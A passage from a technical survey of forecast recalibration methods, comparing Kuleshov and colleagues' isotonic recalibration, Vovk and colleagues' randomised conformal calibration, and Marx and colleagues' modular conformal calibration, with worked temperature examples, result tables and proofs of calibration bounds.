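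They compared the results with two other ways of improving a network's uncertainty estimates. Concrete dropout learns the dropout rates during training, and a deep ensemble averages the predictive distributions of several networks, here five. The entries are the summed squared-gap error on test data, averaged over five random splits:

| Dataset | Linear, before | Linear, after | Network, before | Network, after | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble |
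|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.087 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
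| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.207 | 0.096 |

Recalibration lowered the network's error on all eight datasets, from 0.125 to 0.030 on average. The linear model improved on six and got slightly worse on two, mpg and bank. The recalibrated network also had a lower error than both alternatives on every dataset. That comparison is a little unfair, because an ensemble can be recalibrated too, and Kuleshov and colleagues did not try it.

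Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Six of the network's eight recalibrated errors are below 0.034, the noise floor for the smallest dataset. That figure assumes the eleven levels used in the paper's plots, because Kuleshov and colleagues do not state how many levels the table uses. On a test set as small as that dataset's, a difference of 0.01 between two methods means very little. The large improvements are too large to be explained by noise. For example, the fall from 0.205 to 0.017 is about six times the standard deviation of a calibrated model's error, even on the smallest test set.

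A more serious problem is that Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R on a separate calibration set but, in their experiments, fitted it on the base model's training data. They reported no significant overfitting. Reusing the training data breaks the exchangeability that any guarantee requires. It also tends to make the recalibrated intervals too narrow, because a model usually looks less overconfident on its training outcomes than on new ones. The reuse may have done little harm here, because training dropped half of the network's units at random in each step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data.

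Utpala and Rai's results suggest that one cannot count on this. When they applied isotonic recalibration on ten datasets, it increased the calibration error on five for networks with dropout and on seven for deep ensembles. They attribute the increases to isotonic regression overfitting when data are scarce, and the method did work very well on their two largest datasets.

But scarcity of data cannot be the whole explanation. On the Kin8nm dataset, which has 8,192 examples, recalibration cut the dropout network's error from 12.4 to 0.5 on their scale but raised the ensemble's from 1.2 to 19.1. Both had the same amount of data, and with thousands of points the empirical CDF is accurate to about one percentage point. Utpala and Rai describe the 2018 method as fitting R on the training data. If they did so in their own tests, the base model is the more likely cause, because an ensemble that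 fits its training outcomes closely would produce misleading PIT values no matter how many there were.

Kuleshov and colleagues used larger models in their remaining experiments. One was a convolutional network that estimates the distance to each pixel in a photograph. They fitted R on all the pixels of the training images, and the calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.024 with no loss of accuracy.

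Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon also recalibrated a recurrent network that forecast the daily sales of one grocery item in four shops. They trained it on data up to May 2016 and tested it on the following seven months. The original 90% intervals missed most of the observed sales, while the recalibrated ones contained about 90% of them. This result is encouraging because later data in a time series may differ from earlier data, but it covers only one product.

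They then used the sales forecasts to manage a simulated stock of the item, which cost $1.29, sold for $1.99 and spoiled after five days. Three days a week, a planning algorithm chose how much to order. Total profit, averaged over the four shops, was $61,690 with the recalibrated forecasts, $60,894 with a deep ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout. Recalibrated forecasts therefore earned 1.3% more than the ensemble and 2.7% more than concrete dropout, but Kuleshov and colleagues gave no indication of how much these totals vary by chance. They also did not include the same network without recalibration, so the experiment does not show how much of the profit was due to recalibration.

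Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon promise calibrated forecasts "given enough data". This is correct for a separate calibration set of independent draws, because the empirical CDF of the PIT values converges to the true R at all levels simultaneously. But they give no rate of convergence, so a user with 50 calibration points cannot learn from the paper how far the coverage of the recalibrated 90% quantile may be from 90%.

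## Exact calibration by randomisation: the conformal calibration of Vovk and colleagues

The 2018 method becomes calibrated only as the calibration set grows without limit. Conformal prediction provided an exact result for finite calibration sets. In its original form, the user chose a coverage level and the method returned an interval that contained the new outcome at least that often on average. Vovk, Shen and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to all levels at once in *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction*. They called an algorithm that outputs a whole distribution in this way a conformal predictive system.

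*Conformal calibration* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2019), published in 2020 as *Conformal calibrators*, turned the idea into a method for recalibrating any base model. The recalibrated forecasts are exactly calibrated for a calibration set of any size, even a single point. To achieve this, the method includes a random number in every forecast.

### Keeping the shape of the base model's forecast

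A conformal predictive system needs a calibration score, which increases with y and measures how large y is relative to the prediction. When there are no inputs, the score can be the outcome itself. The next outcome is then equally likely to fall into any of the gaps that past outcomes create, as with PIT values. This is an old procedure, named after the statisticians Dempster and Hill. Vovk (2017) describes it in *Universally consistent predictive distributions* as the simplest non-trivial conformal predictive system.

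When forecasts depended on inputs, the early systems mostly used the plain or standardised residual. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, showed that with either residual the input can't change the shape of the forecast's curve, however much data there is. It can only shift the curve and, with the standardised residual, stretch it.

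This matters when the right shape changes from day to day. Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive before noon, and the base model forecasts an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 12 and 20 degrees, each with standard deviation 1. The standardised residual uses only the mean, 16, and the standard deviation, 4.1. If the common shape has a single peak in the middle, the resulting forecast has its highest density near 16 degrees, where the temperature will almost never fall.

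In *Conformal calibration*, the score is the base model's CDF at y, so the calibration scores are PIT values, as in the 2018 method. The recalibrated forecast therefore takes its shape from the base model. With the nine PIT values from the earlier worked example, the forecast for the day of the cold front has all its jumps between 9.9 and 11.7 degrees or between 18.7 and 22.3 degrees, so it keeps both peaks. The idea came from Vovk, who had used a cruder score of the same kind, the rank of y among the outcomes of training points with similar inputs.

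### The randomised formula

Vovk and colleagues use the term "predictive system" for any procedure that takes training data and a new input and returns a CDF. The base model is a predictive system, and it may be arbitrarily bad. A randomised predictive system also takes a number τ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its output must never decrease when y or τ increases. It must tend to 0 as y → −∞ when τ = 0, and to 1 as y → ∞ when τ = 1, but these limits aren't required for other values of τ.

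Let z₁, …, zₙ be the PIT values of the calibration set and x a new input. The recalibrated forecast is

Q(y, τ) = (#{i : zᵢ < F_x(y)} + τ · #{i : zᵢ = F_x(y)} + τ) / (n + 1),

where # stands for the number of calibration points that meet the condition. Each calibration value below F_x(y) counts as 1 and each tied value as τ. The last τ in the numerator is for the new point, which always ties with itself.

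The nine PIT values were 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20, 0.55, 0.81, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.995. If F_x(y) = 0.40, four of them are smaller and none are tied, so Q = (4 + τ)/10. The base model's 40% quantile therefore gets a new level somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the draw of τ. For the day with a normal forecast of mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the forecast at six temperatures is:

| Temperature (°C) | Base model's CDF | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
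|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 17 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| 19 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 26 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |

### Why the result is exactly uniform

Calibration requires Q(Y, τ) to be uniform when Y is the actual outcome. Suppose first that there are no ties, and let K be the number of calibration values below the new PIT value. The n + 1 values are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank, and K equals each of 0, 1, …, n with probability 1/(n + 1).

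The formula reduces to Q = (K + τ)/(n + 1). Since τ is uniform between 0 and 1, Q is uniform between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1) given K = k. These n + 1 intervals have equal length, cover [0, 1] and are equally probable, so Q is uniform on [0, 1]. With nine calibration points, for example, Q is at most 0.43 if K is 3 or less, which has probability 0.4, or if K = 4 and τ ≤ 0.3, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, for a total of exactly 0.43.

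The argument also holds when values are tied. Suppose m of the n + 1 values are equal and a are smaller. The new value is one of the m with probability m/(n + 1). It then has m − 1 ties besides itself, so Q = (a + mτ)/(n + 1), which is uniform over an interval whose length is also m/(n + 1). With the earlier rainfall forecast, for example, every dry day has a PIT value of 0.6. If four of nine calibration days were dry, a new dry day has Q = (4τ + τ)/10 = τ/2, which is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Five of the ten days are then dry, so the new day had a probability of 1/2 of being one of them.

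Unlike the argument for the 2018 method, the proof needs neither a large calibration set nor a continuous base CDF. But an exactly calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In the earlier example, the model always forecasts a uniform distribution between 18 and 22 degrees, and 15% of outcomes are above 22. With a large calibration set, Q is about 0.85 + 0.15τ at every temperature from 22 degrees upwards. The value of Q at the outcome is uniform, but the forecast contains no information about how far above 22 degrees the temperature might go. Randomisation has only spread the PIT values at 1 over the interval from 0.85 to 1.

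Vovk and colleagues avoid this case by assuming, for simplicity, that the base CDF never equals 0 or 1. They also assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, though Vovk points out that exchangeability is enough.

Only the PIT values have to be exchangeable, not the data. An early draft of *Conformal calibrators* by Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019) gives the example of a base model that always outputs the square of the true conditional CDF. Its PIT values are squares of independent uniform numbers, whatever the season and however the climate drifts, so recalibration still works. According to the draft, however, there is no guarantee in general when the observations are not independent draws from one distribution. If a base model's errors changed with the season, its PIT values would change too.

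### What the randomisation costs

The clearest drawback is that two users with the same model, data and input get different forecasts. The user who draws τ = 0.3 reports a 3% probability of a temperature of 14 degrees or lower, and the user who draws τ = 0.8 reports 8%.

Quantiles can differ far more. In the example, the recalibrated 95% quantile falls inside the last of the ten equally likely gaps, so it is 25.15 degrees if τ is 0.5 or more, and infinite otherwise. The finite limit covers 90% of outcomes and the infinite one covers all of them, which gives the correct average of 95%, but no single user would be happy with either limit. The 90% quantile is 25.15 degrees for every τ strictly between 0 and 1, because exactly nine of the ten gaps lie below it. Without ties, quantiles at levels that are multiples of 1/(n + 1) do not depend on τ, so a user with 99 calibration points can have every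 whole-percentage quantile from 1% to 99% without this problem.

The infinite quantile is possible because Q is not a proper CDF, as it runs from τ/(n + 1) to (n + τ)/(n + 1) instead of from 0 to 1. Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, describe the missing probability as a mass of τ/(n + 1) at minus infinity and (1 − τ)/(n + 1) at plus infinity. Even the CRPS is then infinite, because the forecast CDF does not tend to 0 in the left tail or 1 in the right.

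To compute the CRPS in their experiments, Vovk and colleagues rescaled the values of Q linearly to run from 0 to 1. This turns (k + τ)/(n + 1) into k/n, which removes the random number τ and leaves the empirical CDF of the PIT values. That CDF is the recalibration map of the 2018 method.

The rescaled forecast is no longer exactly calibrated, and with few calibration points the miscalibration is large. In *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, Vovk and colleagues tried a version without τ on house prices with only four calibration points. This version could take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so its values at the outcomes were far from uniform. By the rank argument, one outcome in five gets the value 0 and another one in five gets 1.

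Tudor and colleagues suggest moving the probability at infinity to the lowest and highest jumps instead. They prove that the distribution of the PIT values then differs from uniform by at most 1/(n + 1) at any level. But the forecast still gives zero probability to outcomes outside the range of the jumps, although two in every n + 1 fall there.

The forecast also has no density, because Q is flat between its jumps. Dividing the probability 1/(n + 1) of each jump by the distance to the next one gives a very noisy density, with a tall spike wherever two jumps happen to lie close together. Tudor and colleagues instead smooth the forecast, limiting the smoothing so that the CDF never moves by more than a chosen amount ε. The error bound then becomes ε + 1/(n + 1).

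### Reporting a band instead of a random curve

The effect of τ is usually small. Away from the jumps, Q(y, 1) − Q(y, 0), which Vovk and colleagues call the thickness of the forecast, is exactly 1/(n + 1), apart from ties with the base model's flat stretches. At a jump it is 2/(n + 1) for an untied value, but there are at most n jumps. In the tutorial *Conformal Predictive Distributions*, Toccaceli (2020) describes the output as a "thick" distribution function and says that its thickness soon matters little as the data grow. With 999 calibration points, two users can disagree by at most 0.1 percentage points about the probability of a temperature below a given threshold, unless the threshold is exactly at a jump. This difference is negligible in the middle of the distribution, but for a flood expected once in ten thousand days, a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.001 is almost useless.

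A user can also skip the draw and report both extremes, Q(y, 0) and Q(y, 1). No information is lost, because any random curve is a weighted average of the two:

Q(y, τ) = (1 − τ) · Q(y, 0) + τ · Q(y, 1).

In the example, the probability that the temperature will be 19 degrees or lower is between 0.4 and 0.5.

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, show in what sense such a band is calibrated. If a forecaster already knew the new PIT value, they could add it to the other nine. The empirical CDF of all ten values would be calibrated, as far as a step function can be, because the new value is equally likely to have any rank. At 19 degrees this CDF equals 0.5 if the new outcome is at or below 19 degrees, and 0.4 if it is above. In practice the forecaster can't know in advance which CDF is the right one, but the band covers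 both cases, so it always contains a calibrated forecast.

Any curve inside the band is close to exactly calibrated. One such curve is the piecewise linear map of Dheur and Ben Taieb, which gives 0.43 at 19 degrees and has a density wherever the base model does. The empirical CDF also lies inside the band, since k/n is never below k/(n + 1) or above (k + 1)/(n + 1). This gives the 2018 method the finite-sample guarantee it lacked, provided the calibration set is separate and there are no ties. With 50 calibration points, the probability that an outcome falls below the recalibrated 90% quantile is within 1/51, or about two percentage points, of 90%. That probability is an average over calibration sets, and the error can be larger for a particular set.

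For most users, a smooth curve inside the band is the better choice. It adds at most 1/(n + 1) of calibration error and needs no random number. The randomised formula is still valuable as the exact standard for judging such curves.

The band's thickness depends almost entirely on n, so it doesn't measure how well the training data support the prediction for a particular input. An input unlike anything in the training data gets a band about as thin as any other.

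### Several test points with one calibration set

The guarantee covers one test point at a time. Vovk and colleagues note that when several test points share a calibration set, each recalibrated PIT value is uniform, but the values are not independent. If the nine calibration outcomes happen to be unusually low relative to their forecasts, the recalibrated quantiles will all be too low, and the next hundred outcomes will tend to have high PIT values.

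For independent draws without ties, the correlation between two recalibrated PIT values is n/(n + 1)², which is 0.09 with nine calibration points and just under 0.01 with 99. This correlation is small, but it affects every pair, so it does not average out over many test points. Vovk likewise notes that uniform PIT values alone don't imply that the central 80% interval will cover 80% of outcomes in the long run, whereas uniform and independent ones do.

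Vovk and colleagues restore independence by adding each outcome's PIT value to the calibration set before forecasting the next outcome. In the example, the divisor is 10 for the tenth day's forecast and 11 for the eleventh day's. Proposition 1 of *Conformal calibration* states that the resulting PIT values are uniform and independent if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and each forecast uses a fresh τ.

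When someone turns over a shuffled deck one card at a time, the tenth card is the highest so far with probability one in ten, whatever the order of the first nine. Each card's rank among those seen so far is therefore independent of the earlier ranks, and the same is true of PIT values ranked as they arrive. With a fixed calibration set, every new value is ranked against the same calibration values, so the ranks are dependent.

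The protocol suits forecasts whose outcomes arrive soon, such as tomorrow's temperature, but not those whose outcomes take years. The base model must also stay fixed, because retraining it on the new outcomes would make their PIT values incomparable with future ones. Vovk and colleagues recommend the protocol as a way to debug software. If the recalibrated PIT values are clearly not uniform, or each one resembles the previous one, either the code is wrong or the data are not independent draws from one distribution.

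### Split, cross-conformal and full versions

The method described so far is the split version, which sets calibration data aside. Two other versions use every observation for both training and calibration:

| Version | Calibration data | Training runs | Exactly calibrated | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | A held-out part | One | Yes | Any |
| Cross-conformal | All observations, in K parts | K | No | Any |
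| Full | All observations | One per candidate outcome and test input, unless there is a shortcut | Yes | Only some |

In the split version, the modeller must decide how much data to hold back for calibration. In experiments with the plain residual as the score, Vovk and colleagues found 100 or 200 calibration points reasonable. Using more improved the CRPS only slightly and eventually left too little data to train the model.

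The cross-conformal version divides the data into K folds. For each fold, the modeller trains the base model on the other K − 1 and computes the PIT values of the held-out fold. A new input then gets K CDFs, one from each trained model. For a candidate outcome y, the modeller compares each fold's PIT values with the value at y of the CDF from the same model, adds the counts over all folds, and uses the randomised formula with n as the total number of observations.

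The rank argument now fails, because each observation has a PIT value from only one model but the test point has one from each. In an extreme case, there are two folds of one observation each, and training is so unstable that each model shifts each forecast by a separate large random amount. The test point's PIT value then exceeds the observation's with probability ½ in each fold, independently of the other fold. The number of folds in which it does so is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, whereas calibration requires ⅓ each. Too many PIT values fall in the middle, so central intervals are too wide.

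Vovk and colleagues expect this kind of error when the training procedure is random and unstable. They also cite a general result that limits error in the other direction. Doubling the cross-conformal values gives valid p-values, so an outcome can fall below the nominal 5% quantile at most 10% of the time.

In practice the loss of exactness was minor. Vovk and colleagues compared the two versions on five datasets with three kinds of base model, using the plain residual as the score. The cross-conformal version's calibration curves stayed fairly close to the diagonal, and its median CRPS was lower than the other version's in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest improvement was 18%, for a random forest on a dataset of 308 yacht experiments. These figures are the best each version achieved over a range of settings, so they overstate the performance of both. But the cross-conformal results hardly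 varied with the number of folds, so a user could expect similar results without tuning.

The full version keeps the exact guarantee and trains on all the data. For every candidate outcome y, it adds the new input with that outcome to the training data, retrains the model and computes the scores of all n + 1 points. This treats every point alike, so the rank argument holds. Retraining a neural network for each candidate is impractical, but least squares and a few other methods have formulas that avoid the retraining.

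The result may also fail to be a distribution function. Raising y changes the retrained model and therefore the scores of the other points. If one of those scores rises faster than the new point's score and overtakes it, Q falls as y increases. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025) note in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* that the split version avoids this problem for residual scores, because its model does not depend on y.

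Even with least squares, Q can decrease as y rises. Let h be the leverage of the new input, meaning the amount by which the fitted value there rises when y rises by 1. The new point's residual then rises by 1 − h, and another point's residual may rise by more if h is above 0.5. Vovk and colleagues proved that with ordinary residuals, Q never decreases if h is below 0.5, and that this is the highest threshold that guarantees it. If each residual instead comes from a fit that leaves out its own point, the leverage of every training input must be below 0.5. Dividing each ordinary residual by √(1 − h), where h is now that point's own leverage, removes the need for any such condition.

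Few other models have such a convenient correction. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* proposes a different full version that works with any method of point prediction. For each candidate outcome, this version retrains the model and adds the residuals to the model's prediction for the new input, which gives a CDF. The band between the lowest and highest of these CDFs always contains a calibrated forecast, but with some regression methods it is too thick to be useful. Allen and colleagues note that conformal predictive systems typically use the split version because retraining takes so much computation.

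## Modular conformal calibration: choosing the prediction, the score and the interpolation

The 2018 method and the randomised method of Vovk and colleagues both start by computing PIT values on a calibration set and sorting them. They differ only in how they turn a new PIT value's position among the sorted ones into a probability. Residuals can also replace the PIT values. Marx and colleagues built a general recipe from these observations and called it modular conformal calibration. The user chooses the prediction, the score and the interpolation separately, and one theorem covers every combination.

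The recalibrated forecast has the form

H[x](y) = q(φ(f(x), y)),

where f is the base model, φ is the calibration score and q is the recalibration map, which an interpolation algorithm fits to the n sorted calibration scores. To find the probability that tomorrow's temperature will be 23 degrees or lower, the user computes the prediction f(x), measures with φ how large 23 is relative to it, and converts the score to a probability with q. Because φ increases with y and q never decreases, H never falls as y rises.

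The input x affects H only through f(x). Two days with the same prediction therefore get the same recalibrated forecast, even if their weather readings are very different.

### A score for each kind of prediction

The only condition on the base model is that its training data exclude the calibration set. It may output one number, an interval, several quantiles, a whole distribution or the predictions of several models. Marx and colleagues suggest a score for each type of output. The last column gives the score of an outcome of 23 degrees on the day whose forecast is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. The interval and quantile examples use that forecast's central 80% interval and its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

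| Output of the base model | Calibration score | Score of 23 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction f | y − f | 3 |
| Interval from f₁ to f₂ | (y − f₁)/(f₂ − f₁) | 1.09 |
| Quantiles f₁ < … < f_K at levels α₁ < … < α_K | α_k at each f_k, with straight lines between them and slope 1 outside | 1.34 |
| Distribution, PIT score | F_x(y) | 0.933 |
| Distribution, z-score | (y − mean)/(standard deviation) | 1.5 |
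| Ensemble | Sum of the members' scores | Depends on the members |

The 2018 paper already included the residual and the standardised residual, here called the z-score. The interval score works much like the z-score. It is 0 at the lower end of the predicted interval and 1 at the upper end, so recalibration shifts and stretches one common shape to fit each interval.

The quantile score is more flexible, because the spacing of the predicted quantiles can differ from day to day and the recalibrated forecast keeps that spacing. It is weaker in the tails, because beyond the outermost quantiles it measures the excess in degrees, regardless of how uncertain that day's forecast is. Suppose the highest predicted quantile is the 90% quantile, and 5% of calibration outcomes exceed it by more than 3 degrees. The recalibrated 95% quantile is then 3 degrees above it every day, whether the weather is calm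 or stormy. The score also needs the quantiles in increasing order, which a neural network doesn't always produce, so it is safer to sort them first.

When the model predicts a distribution, the user can choose either the PIT value or the z-score as the score. The choice makes little difference for normal forecasts but can matter greatly for other shapes. For example, on a day when a cold front may or may not arrive, the forecast has two peaks, and only the PIT score preserves both.

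Marx and colleagues prefer the z-score because rounding can make different PIT values identical. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, a normal CDF rounds to exactly 1 for values more than about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. A badly overconfident model can have many outcomes that far above its predicted mean. They would all get a PIT value of 1 and be indistinguishable in recalibration, but their z-scores would still differ.

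The effect of adding up an ensemble's scores depends on which scores they are. The sum of the members' PIT values is proportional to the average of their CDFs, so when members disagree about the mean, the recalibrated forecast spreads out. The sum of their z-scores doesn't have this property. Write μ_k and σ_k for the mean and standard deviation predicted by member k. Then

Σ (y − μ_k)/σ_k = A · (y − m), with A = Σ 1/σ_k and m = (Σ μ_k/σ_k)/A.

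This is the residual from a weighted average of the means, and its scale depends only on the σ_k. If two members predict 10 and 30 degrees with the same standard deviation, the forecast is centred on 20 and is no wider than if both had predicted 20. For an ensemble of point predictions, the summed residuals likewise do not reflect disagreement between members. Disagreement is often the reason for using an ensemble, so the PIT score seems the better choice for ensembles.

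Some newer models output only random samples from their predictive distribution. For these models, *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) ranks the outcome among m generated values, which places it in one of m + 1 gaps, and uses a random draw to set its position within the gap. The method then reweights the generated values for each new input. Its finite-sample theorem covers the randomised transformation of PIT values, but the forecast that users work with is a deterministic approximation to that transformation.

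### Four ways to interpolate

The interpolation algorithm decides what happens at and between the n calibration scores. Let s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ be the sorted scores, and let u be a score between sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁. Marx and colleagues describe four algorithms:

- The naive algorithm sets q(u) = i/n, which gives a step function.
- The linear algorithm sets q(sᵢ) = i/(n + 1) and joins these points with straight lines.
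- The random algorithm sets q(u) = (i + U)/(n + 1), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.
- The fourth algorithm fits a neural autoregressive flow, a neural network built so that its output can only rise with its input, and so gets a smooth curve close to the same points as the linear algorithm.

With the nine PIT values 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20, 0.55, 0.81, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.995, the first three give:

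| PIT value u | Naive | Linear | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9 to 1 |

The naive and random maps have jumps, so their forecasts have no density. The linear map's forecasts have a density, but it is rough. By the chain rule, the recalibrated density is the base model's density times the slope of q. In the example, the slope is 2 between the PIT values 0.93 and 0.98, and 6.7 between 0.98 and 0.995. The density therefore more than triples abruptly at 24.11 degrees, the 98% quantile of the base forecast. This happens because two of the nine PIT values happened to be close together, not because of any change in the weather.

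The flow removes such jumps, at the price of training a network for each recalibration. Dheur and Ben Taieb proposed a cheaper smooth map based on kernel density estimation. It replaces each step of the empirical CDF with an S-shaped logistic curve:

q(u) = (1/n) Σ σ(100 · (u − zᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This map loses probability at the ends. With the nine PIT values, the printed formula gives 0.035 at u = 0 and 0.945 at u = 1 instead of 0 and 1, so about 9% of the probability is missing until the user rescales the curve. The loss is largest when many PIT values are close to 0 or 1, as they are for an overconfident model.

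Tudor and colleagues propose quantile matching, which computes conformal quantiles only at levels the user picks, for instance with more of them in the upper tail, and builds the distribution from those quantiles. With n levels, it coincides with the version of Vovk's forecast that has no random number. They then smooth the resulting CDF, keeping within their limit on how far it may move. For the Epanechnikov kernel, a common choice for smoothing, a formula gives the largest bandwidth within this limit, so no search is needed.

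The older recalibration maps are still in use. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) fits its map by isotonic regression, as Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon did in 2018, and lists kernel density estimation and the empirical CDF as alternatives.

### Why every combination is nearly calibrated

By the rank argument, a good map should send the i-th smallest score to about i/(n + 1). Marx and colleagues call an interpolation algorithm λ-accurate if, for any n distinct scores,

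(i − λ)/(n + 1) ≤ q(sᵢ) ≤ (i + λ)/(n + 1) for every i from 1 to n.

The linear algorithm has λ = 0. The flow would reach λ = 0 only with an infinitely wide network, but Marx and colleagues report that 200 units reduced the error below numerical precision. The kernel map has no fixed λ. If all the PIT values lie within a thousandth of each other, the logistic curves smooth over the differences between them, so q is close to ½ at every value, including the smallest.

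Theorem 1 bounds the calibration error of the recalibrated forecast. If the scores have a continuous distribution, then for every level p between 0 and 1

|P(H[X](Y) ≤ p) − p| ≤ (1 + λ)/(n + 1).

The proof uses only the rank argument and the fact that q never decreases. Let S be the score of the new point, so H[X](Y) = q(S).

For the upper bound, take i to be the smallest whole number above p(n + 1) + λ. Then q(sᵢ) is at least (i − λ)/(n + 1), which is more than p. Whenever q(S) ≤ p, it follows that q(S) < q(sᵢ), and hence S < sᵢ. The new score is below the i-th smallest calibration score with probability i/(n + 1). Since i is at most p(n + 1) + λ + 1,

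P(q(S) ≤ p) ≤ i/(n + 1) ≤ p + (1 + λ)/(n + 1).

If i is greater than n, there is no such sᵢ, but then the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound still holds.

For the lower bound, take j to be the largest whole number that is at most p(n + 1) − λ. Now q(sⱼ) is at most (j + λ)/(n + 1), which is at most p. So whenever S ≤ sⱼ, q(S) ≤ p. That event has probability j/(n + 1), and j is greater than p(n + 1) − λ − 1, so

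P(q(S) ≤ p) ≥ j/(n + 1) ≥ p − (1 + λ)/(n + 1).

If j is below 1, the bound on the right is negative and there is nothing to prove.

With nine calibration points, linear interpolation and p = 0.43, the proof uses i = 5 and j = 4, so the forecast value at the outcome is at most 0.43 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Linear interpolation is exact at the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. For example, q(S) ≤ 0.4 if and only if S is at most the fourth-smallest score.

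The bound does not depend on the base model or the score. Even φ = y, a score that ignores the prediction, satisfies the theorem, but it yields the same forecast every day, roughly the overall distribution of outcomes. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that a poor score leaves the guarantee intact but harms sharpness or the log-likelihood. The reason to choose one score over another is therefore the quality of the forecasts.

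The condition that scores never tie excludes some ordinary cases. A regression tree predicts the same number for every input in the same leaf, so if the outcomes are whole numbers, such as counts of bicycle hires, many residuals will coincide. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and makes the theorem apply again, though it reintroduces a little of the randomness that linear interpolation was meant to avoid.

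### The earlier methods as special cases

Marx and colleagues use the framework to place the two earlier methods side by side:

| Method | Base model | Score | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Distribution | PIT value | Linear |
| Vovk and colleagues | Distribution | PIT value | Random |

The comparison reduces the difference between the two methods to what happens inside each gap, although neither match is quite exact.

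The 2018 algorithm, as Kuleshov and colleagues printed it, maps the i-th smallest PIT value to i/n rather than i/(n + 1). The difference, i/(n(n + 1)), is largest at i = n, where it equals 1/(n + 1), so λ = 1. Theorem 1 then gives a bound of 2/(n + 1), whereas Marx and colleagues state a bound of 1/(n + 1) for the 2018 algorithm.

Whether the smaller figure is correct depends on how the user fills the gaps. The plain empirical CDF lies inside Vovk's band, so the stated bound holds for it, although this does not follow from Theorem 1.

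With straight lines between the points, as in scikit-learn, the error can come close to 2/(n + 1). This can happen when a model is so overconfident that the largest PIT values differ from 1 by amounts such as 10⁻², 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. With nine calibration points, the new PIT value is the largest of the ten with probability 0.1, and the recalibrated CDF is then 1 at the outcome. The new value is the second largest with probability 0.1 as well. It then lies almost at the top of the gap between the eighth and ninth calibration values, so the straight line gives it a value just under 1. The outcome therefore exceeds the recalibrated 99% quantile on about 20% of days. Dividing by n + 1 instead of n reduces this to about 10%. With 999 calibration points the two versions would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but dividing by n + 1 is still better and takes no extra work.

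Vovk's method differs from random interpolation only in how it treats ties. It counts each tied calibration value as τ, whereas random interpolation counts it as 1. In the rainfall example, where four of the nine days are dry, random interpolation therefore gives a new dry day a value between 0.4 and 0.5, but exact calibration requires a value between 0 and 0.5. The difference disappears for continuous scores, because ties have probability zero.

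The bound in Theorem 1 is loose for random interpolation. This method maps sᵢ to (i + U)/(n + 1), so its λ is 1 and the theorem bounds its error by 2/(n + 1). The separate argument about ranks shows that its error is actually zero.

Anyone implementing the framework from the paper should also know about a misprint in its introductory example. The ranking function there is

q(t) = (1/n) Σ 1{t ≤ Sᵢ},

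the share of calibration scores that are at least t. This share falls as t rises. With the nine PIT values it is 5/9 at 0.40 and 3/9 at 0.90, so the resulting "CDF" would decrease with temperature. The inequality should be Sᵢ ≤ t. A check of calibration alone would barely notice the mistake, because one minus a uniform variable is also uniform.

### The connection with conformal intervals

Conformal prediction usually outputs intervals. Two groups had applied it to PIT values before the modular framework appeared. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Distributional conformal prediction*, measure how unusual an outcome is by the distance of its PIT value from ½. Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern (2019), in *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators*, take two quantiles of the held-out PIT values and convert them back into outcomes. They call this method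 Dist-split.

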